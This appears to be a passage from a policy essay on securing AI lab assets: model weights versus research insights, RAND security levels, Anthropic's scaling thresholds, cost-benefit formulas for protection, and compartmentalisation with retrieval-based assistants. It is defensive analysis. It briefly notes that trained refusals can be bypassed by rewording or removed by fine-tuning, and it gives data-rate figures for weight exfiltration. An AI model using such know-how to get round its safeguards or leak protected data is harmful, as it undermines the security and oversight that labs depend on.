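A lab can choose a different level for each asset. RAND gives the example of a lab that guards its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. One reason to do this is that the weights may be the more likely target (see section 1). Another is that level 4 for insights affects everyone who knows something worth stealing, while level 4 for weights mainly affects the people who run the servers.

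### When the weights contain the insights

A lab can protect its model weights and its research insights at different security levels only if the two are stored separately. If the lab fine-tunes its research model on its design documents, the resulting file contains both. That file needs at least the higher of the two levels, because anything lower would expose the model or the insights to attackers the lab meant to stop.

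People can also learn an insight by questioning the model, without access to its file, so access to its answers needs the same level of protection the lab chose for insights.

| Lab's chosen levels | File, if trained without insights | File, if trained on insights | Access to the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 4, insights 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Weights 2, insights 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

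In RAND's example (the first row), training on insights doesn't change the file's level, because the file was already at level 4. The rule makes a difference in the second row. Thinking Machines Lab built its in-house assistant from a small model that anyone can download (section 2). If a lab trained such an assistant on the recipe for its next frontier model, the file would need level 4, and so would every chat window in which staff use it, even though the lab might otherwise treat the assistant as ordinary office software.

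The higher level is only a minimum. The lab chose level 4 by comparing the cost of protection with the loss of the weights alone, but a thief would now get the insights too. The larger loss might justify more protection than either asset needed separately.

Guarding the model file at level 4 also does little to protect the insights if the original documents stay at level 2, because an attacker who wants the insights will go after the documents. A lab that thinks its insights deserve level 4 has to protect the documents, the code and the people who know the insights at that level, as well as the model.

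One of the level 2 measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend comes close to the higher-of-two rule, though they do not state the rule. They advise labs to review any use of insights as training data, to run the resulting model only inside the security boundary that protects those insights, and to make sure its answers do not carry much information outside it. They also advise against training models indiscriminately on highly sensitive insights if outsiders can see the models' outputs. RAND considers level 2 ordinary good practice with little operational burden, so any lab with secrets could adopt this measure now. But the measure leaves open whether a lab should strengthen the boundary once it contains a model worth more than the documents.

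American rules for classified documents are similar. Under Executive Order 13526 (2009), anyone who summarises or restates classified information has to carry its markings over to the new document. A document that draws on several sources takes the highest classification among them. Officials can also classify a collection of unclassified facts if they reveal something more when combined, and a model trained on thousands of routine experiment logs could similarly reveal more than the individual logs do. No government appears to have published a rule on whether weights trained on classified data inherit its classification.

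The nearest public example concerns a model's capability rather than its training data. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes a voluntary American scheme for reviewing frontier models before release. The government would reportedly keep a submitted model in a high-security environment for a 30-day review, log access in detail and limit employees' use of it. Fortune notes that this might stop a company's own staff from using their best model. For a lab like Anthropic, where AI leads a quarter of research and development, a month without that model would be a significant loss.

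### What developers tie protection to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) sets a threshold for automated research. A company reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because that does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

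For developers past this threshold, Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and the company does not promise to follow it alone. It argues that if one developer paused to build strong protections while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep central records of all critical AI development and have outsiders review its risk reports. The recommended level also depends on who might steal the model. Developers that follow a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats.

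Anthropic's view of whether it had reached the threshold changed within three months. In August 2026 the company said it had not, though with less confidence than before, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On November 10 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, as Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's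 future research.

Including expected models makes sense for security, because strong protections take years to build. In May 2026 Anthropic set a target of July 2027 for completing most of a long list of internal security improvements. That date is eight months after it announced that it had met the threshold. The company also doubted that isolated networks, which are part of RAND's level 4 for insights, would be feasible within one to two years. RAND intends its lists as benchmarks, so a lab could reach level 4 by other means, but Anthropic seems unlikely to reach that level for insights soon.

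None of Anthropic's triggers depends on whether a model learned the company's secrets. Anthropic does plan to monitor its training data, but for tampering and for consistency with its published principles for how Claude should behave. In October 2024, it planned to restrict access to its training techniques and to give researchers tools that do not require direct access to weights. These plans protect techniques and weights separately, as RAND does, but include no rule for weights that contain the techniques.

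Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard and RAND's security level 3 have similar numbers but different requirements. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop, while RAND's level 3 covers insiders. The experts RAND consulted considered the greatest threat to insights to be spying through people, including staff who talk too freely.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tied security to capability in the 2025 versions of their policies, though they may have changed the details since. OpenAI required stronger security once a model could help each OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. Google DeepMind recommended roughly SL3 for a model that greatly speeds up AI development and SL4 for one that fully automates it.

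Laws could rely on simpler criteria. Anthropic (2026) proposed American legislation that would cover developers based on their spending on research and training, with a capability threshold to be considered later. The proposal treats theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whatever the weights contain.

A rule based only on capability can miss a weak assistant that has learned valuable secrets, and it gives two equally capable models the same protection even if only one has learned which expensive experiments failed. Anthropic's pace test is also limited as a guide to theft because it measures what happens at Anthropic, with its own chips and staff.

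Still, a model's capability is much easier to test than what it has learned, and weights retain few details unless a lab makes an effort to teach them (section 2). It would also make sense for the lab to record which internal datasets went into each model. Its security staff could then apply the higher-of-two rule without working out what the model remembers.

### Weighing the two views

A lab doesn't have to settle whether the capacity claim is true before deciding how much to spend. Let q be the probability that it is true. Let V₁ be the loss from a theft if the claim is true, and V₂ the loss if it is false. If extra protection reduces the chance of theft by Δp, it is worth its cost C when

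C < Δp[qV₁ + (1 − q)V₂].

Solving for q gives

q > (C/Δp − V₂)/(V₁ − V₂).

With the illustrative values C = 1, Δp = 0.2, V₁ = 20 and V₂ = 2, the right-hand side is (5 − 2)/18, or 1/6. A lab that thinks the capacity claim is probably false could therefore still have good reason to pay for the protection. The right-hand side rises quickly as the cost, C, increases.

| Cost of protection (C) | Probability that the capacity claim must exceed |
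|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 72% |
| 4 | 100%, so the protection is never worth it |

Protection that costs less than 0.4 is worth buying even if the capacity claim is false, because the model has other uses. Whether a measure is worth buying depends only on the ratio of its cost, C, to its effectiveness, Δp, so halving its effectiveness has the same effect as doubling its cost.

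A lab should apply the formula to each step up the scale separately, because the same beliefs can justify one step but not the next. Suppose moving from level 3 to level 4 costs 1 and reduces the chance of theft by 0.2, while moving from level 4 to level 5 costs another 3 and reduces it by another 0.15. The first step is worth taking if q is above 1/6. The second is not worth taking at any q, because 3 ÷ 0.15 is 20, which is equal to V₁.

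The value of q should also depend on the thief. The criminals and small groups that level 3 stops would gain little research capacity because they lack chips. Level 4 adds protection against states, and in section 4's example, a state with large clusters gained the most among the larger recipients. The capacity claim is therefore more likely to be true of the thefts that level 4 prevents than of thefts in general.

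States would also find an attempt cheap. RAND estimates that a standard state operation costs up to $10 million and that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 a year. Ten million dollars is about 0.1% of the $9 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on research and development compute in 2025. A state might reasonably make the attempt even if it expected the model to save it only a small fraction of such spending.

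The lab pays for the protection, but other people bear part of the loss from a theft. Suppose the lab would bear only 8 of the loss of 20 in the example, and 1 of the loss of 2. It would then want the extra protection only if q were above 57%, while society as a whole would want it if q were above 17%. If q is 30%, the lab will choose too little protection even if it judges its own interests correctly.

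### What protection costs

RAND's 20 experts disagreed most about measures that would slow research or change how a lab works. Those who wanted strong security and those who stressed its expense generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive. They disagreed about whether the benefits justified the cost for a particular organisation, which is a disagreement about C and V in the formula.

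Another dispute was mainly about Δp. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most intelligence experts thought they were essential for defending against states. Only one participant specialised in AI research, so the group probably knew more about attacks than about how much the defences would slow research.

Nobody appears to have measured that slowdown, but its effect on a lab's lead is easy to calculate. If security slows research by 10%, the lab loses about five weeks of progress in a year, and a 50% slowdown raises the loss to six months.

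In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage considers a 50% slowdown untenable for a company in a competitive market. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, was writing soon after GPT-4.5 was released in early 2025, when he thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. By "security doomers" he means people who think that labs cannot protect AI systems from capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it.

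Brundage acknowledges that strict security has drawbacks. If fewer people can see a research problem, fewer can help solve it, and staff who find the rules unbearable may leave for a competitor. American labs also rely on many foreign researchers, so they could not require everyone to have a government security clearance. Because a theft may never become public, a company can harm national security without facing any consequences.

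But Brundage argues that labs can protect weights at a reasonable cost. The files are very large, and almost nobody needs direct access to them, including the researchers who use the models. A lab can therefore let questions and answers pass in and out of a data centre while making it very hard for the weights to leave. He compares this to protecting the secret keys behind internet encryption, which their owners routinely keep safe even though billions of people depend on them every day.

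In his plan, several people would have to approve any transfer of weights out of a data centre, and equipment on the cables would limit the type and amount of data that could pass. He wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing the technology, including chips that keep a model encrypted while it runs. Sharing the cost would reduce C for every lab, which in the formula helps as much as making the protection more effective.

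Brundage suspects protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much, because people can remember them and pass them on in a sentence or two. METR had a related difficulty when it assessed Anthropic, because some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what the company had asked it to remove. Brundage also thinks algorithmic secrets matter mainly because they help people make better weights or use them better. His position is close to RAND's example, which protects weights at level 4 and insights at level 2.

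This plan only partly suits an internal research model trained on secrets. Brundage lists weights trained on very sensitive data among those most worth guarding, but his method protects the file, not the model's answers. If a lab lets 1 gigabyte a day leave its data centre, a 2-terabyte model would take five and a half years to get out. Dean puts a month's most valuable insights at 10 kilobytes, which would take about a second.

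Strict limits could also conflict with how labs use these models. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. At a typical four bytes per token, that is about 520 gigabytes, or about a quarter of the size of a 2-terabyte model. Strict limits are practical only if most of the agents' work stays inside the data centre and people outside receive short summaries.

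### An assistant that has learned everything

Compartmentalisation means dividing secrets so that each person or system can access only the part they need. RAND treats it as the central principle for protecting insights, and illustrates it with an imaginary lab where one team has a recipe for training models with much less compute. Dr Chen, who works on another team, wants to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data.

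With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the training team's leader sends Chen a summary instead. At level 3, the summary passes through a monitored channel between two formal compartments. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, and Chen's computer tracks every document she makes from the summary. At level 5, she does not know who works on the recipe, and staff carry the summary between buildings on a storage device.

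Now suppose the lab has trained an assistant on both teams' files. Chen can ask it which data would suit the current recipe and get an answer within seconds. Nobody has approved a transfer, the log records only an ordinary question, and Chen may not realise that part of the answer came from another compartment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal coding assistants and research agents might reveal compartmented information in this way.

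The strictest levels would make such an assistant almost unusable. At level 4, the lab's systems mark every file derived from a protected one. The assistant's weights derive from every compartment, so they would carry every mark. Every answer would too, because the lab cannot reliably tell which documents shaped it. Only people cleared for all the compartments could use the assistant. Level 5 bars staff in the most sensitive compartments from working in any others, so nobody would be allowed to use it.

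The lab could train the assistant to refuse questions about other compartments. This would prevent many accidental disclosures, but a disloyal employee might get around it by rewording the question. It would hardly slow down someone who had the weights, because they could train the refusals away.

Strict compartments would also make such a model much less useful. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, described in section 3, records from other research set-ups helped Claude choose better experiments. A model confined to one team's records would lose that help. New projects would lose the most, because they have few records of their own.

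### Three ways to build the model

The lab can keep its secrets out of the weights and let the model retrieve them from files. The harness would then fetch only documents the person asking is allowed to see. If someone changes teams, the lab can withdraw their access the same day, which it cannot do with knowledge in the weights. At level 3, RAND similarly recommends that systems assemble sensitive components only while a job is running and remove them afterwards.

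Using retrieval instead of training may not make the model much less useful. In a small test described in section 2, retrieval worked slightly better than training on rewritten texts, and the experiment records in section 3 helped Claude without any training.

But retrieval keeps secrets separate only if the lab enforces permissions carefully. An agent that can search everything is as dangerous as a model trained on everything, so each agent needs permissions as narrow as those of the person it works for. Managing these permissions is a lot of work for a company running tens of thousands of agents. The lab also has to check the agents' session records before training on them, for the reason given in section 2.

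A lab could train a separate model for each compartment by starting with a base model that had seen no secrets and fine-tuning a copy on each team's work. Someone who stole one copy would get one team's secrets and the full general ability of the base model. A lab with ten copies would therefore have ten files that all needed strong protection.

To save space, the lab could keep one base model and store only the changes made by each team's training, which can take up less than a hundredth of the space of a full copy. But smaller files are easier to steal, which weakens Brundage's argument from size. A thief would still need the base model to use the stolen files.

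The third option is to train one model on everything and protect it as strictly as its most sensitive contents require. This keeps the benefit of learning across teams and suits a small group that already works under strict rules. It is a poor fit for a whole company, because if a tenth of the staff handle the most sensitive work, the other nine-tenths have to accept the same restrictions or give up the model.

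| Design | What stolen weights would contain | Do compartments still work? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets retrieved from files | General ability only | Yes, if permissions are narrow | Managing permissions and session records |
| A model for each compartment | General ability and one team's secrets | Yes | Many models to train and guard, and no learning across teams |
| One model trained on everything | General ability and all teams' secrets | No | Strict rules for everyone who uses it |

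Retrieval seems the best default, because it preserves most of the usefulness and lets a lab protect weights and insights separately, as RAND intended. But the lab would still need to guard the weights, because a thief would gain the model's general research ability under any of the three designs.

Training a model on a lab's secrets gives thieves a second place to steal them from. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone steals the weights and, independently, a 30% chance that someone steals the documents. If the secrets stay out of the weights, the chance of losing them is 30%. If the lab trains on them, the chance rises to 37%. If losing the secrets would do 10 units of harm, training on them adds 0.7 units of expected harm. The lab should do it only if a model trained on the secrets is worth at least 0.7 units more than one that looks them up.

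If the documents were so poorly guarded that the lab had a 90% chance of losing the secrets in them, training a model on the documents would raise that chance only to 91%. Such a lab would gain little by keeping its secrets out of the weights, and should spend its money on protecting the documents first.
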